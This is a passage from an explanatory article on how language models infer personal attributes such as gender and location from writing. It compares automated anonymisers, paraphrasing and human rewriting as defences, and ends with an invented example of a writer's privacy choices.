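The second round changed "Spice Girls" to "popular bands" but left the neon windbreakers and shoulder pads, and the attacker again used them to work out the period. To hide the period, the writer would have to cut the fashions that the joke is about. The system removed facts but left some of the style, including "lol" and "haha", which the attacker cited as signs that the writer was unlikely to belong to a much older generation.

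Broad attributes are harder to hide than narrow ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still infer the writer's country in 46.1% of cases but the city in only 1.3%. Inferring a city usually depends on a few specific references, while many small clues can point to a country. Gender is probably more like country than city, since almost any subject can slightly change the odds that the writer is a man or a woman.

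Staab and colleagues describe a user who wrote about shades of lipstick. The system removed every mention that the writer was female, but GPT-4 still guessed her gender correctly from the topic. The researchers weren't sure whether to count the text as anonymous, because the model was relying on a statistical tendency rather than direct evidence. That distinction doesn't matter to a writer who wants to hide her gender, but it does to one who wants to be able to deny it. The system did make GPT-4 rely on such tendencies more often.

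The results also depend on the attacker. In the fifth round, GPT-4 overestimated its success by about four points compared with Claude 3 Opus and a large Llama model, possibly because it kept looking for the kinds of clue it had already removed. Staab and colleagues offer no guarantee against a stronger model or one with background knowledge about the writer.

### Paraphrasing compared with editing the content

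Staab and colleagues also tested Dipper, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters. It improved privacy only slightly and damaged the texts considerably. This shows that heavy rewording is a poor defence against a language model when the facts stay the same, although the test isn't a pure comparison between style and content because Dipper wasn't given the attributes to hide.

People who rewrite texts by hand have the same problem. For *Beyond PII*, 240 US adults each rewrote four short synthetic comments. The researchers told them which attribute a language model could infer and asked them to prevent the inference while preserving the meaning. Only 28% of the rewrites succeeded. This was better than Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, but worse than ChatGPT with the same instructions.

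Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. Making details more abstract or ambiguous worked better. Participants chose their own strategies, so those who generalised may have been more careful or had easier texts. The researchers had also picked comments from which a model could infer an attribute, often through facts about the writer's life, and this selection favours changes to content. Paraphrasing might matter more in a long history of ordinary posts, where small habits of style add up.

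The participants often didn't know what to change. Before the researchers revealed the attribute, participants were only a little better than chance at judging what a model could infer.

### Smaller and more selective anonymisers

Sending a private text to a company's model to anonymise it creates a new privacy risk. Staab and colleagues found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which a user with suitable hardware can run privately, nearly matched GPT-4. Later researchers have tried to use much smaller models. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) records the guesses and edits of large models and trains a small model on them. The small model learns to rewrite a text, infer attributes from it and judge how much of its usefulness remains, so it can check its own work. *GRASP* (2026) trains one model in the same three skills and adds reinforcement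 learning that rewards rewrites for improving the balance between privacy and meaning.

Other systems give users more control over that balance or try to change less of the text. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) lets users state how much privacy and usefulness they require and adapts its instructions to the task. The system in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* uses a model's attention (the weights it gives to different words) to find revealing words, then edits the steps that lead to a guess. The paper says that anonymisation "merely reduces" the sensitive information available to an attacker.

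Better models can bring a rewrite closer to the limit by finding more clues and doing less damage to the text, but they can't lower the limit while the message stays the same. Beyond that point, a writer can gain more privacy only by leaving out some of the content.

### Choices for a writer

In this invented example, a woman in her forties wants to tell a story about dinner.

| Choice | Result | Attacker it can defeat | Cost |
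|---|---|---|---|
| Post it unchanged | omg my hubby burnt the yummy lasagne on our 20th anniversary!! | – | – |
| Change the phrasing | My husband burnt the delicious lasagne on our twentieth anniversary. | A profiler that relies on slang, spelling and punctuation | The excited tone |
| Generalise the details | My partner burnt dinner on our anniversary. | One that also looks for direct statements about the writer's life | The husband, the dish and the 20 years |
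| Omit the details | Dinner got burnt last night. | One that infers facts from the relationship or the occasion | Most of the story |
| Avoid the subject | No post | One that relies on the topic | The whole message |

Changing the phrasing keeps the facts, but it also keeps "husband" and the 20 years of marriage, which a language model or a careful reader would notice at once. Generalising such details, for example by replacing "husband" with "partner", removes most of this evidence without making the story false. It works best together with new phrasing, because "omg my partner burnt the yummy lasagne!!" still contains expressive words.

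General terms hide a writer's gender only if women and men both use them. Otherwise, a retrained attacker could learn to treat "my partner" as a sign of a woman.

Leaving out a fact hides it only if the writer leaves it out everywhere. One mention of "my hubby" in an old comment would reveal what the edits removed to anyone who can link the comment to the edited post. Evidence from topics also accumulates across posts. In the example of the salon and the stadium, the place alone let a profiler guess gender with 70% accuracy from one post. If a writer published 21 such posts and chose the place independently each time, a majority vote over them would be right about 97% of the time, even if a program had removed every trace of style. Real people return to the same subjects, so each new post usually adds less than this calculation assumes, but avoiding a subject once gives little protection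 to someone who writes about it every week.
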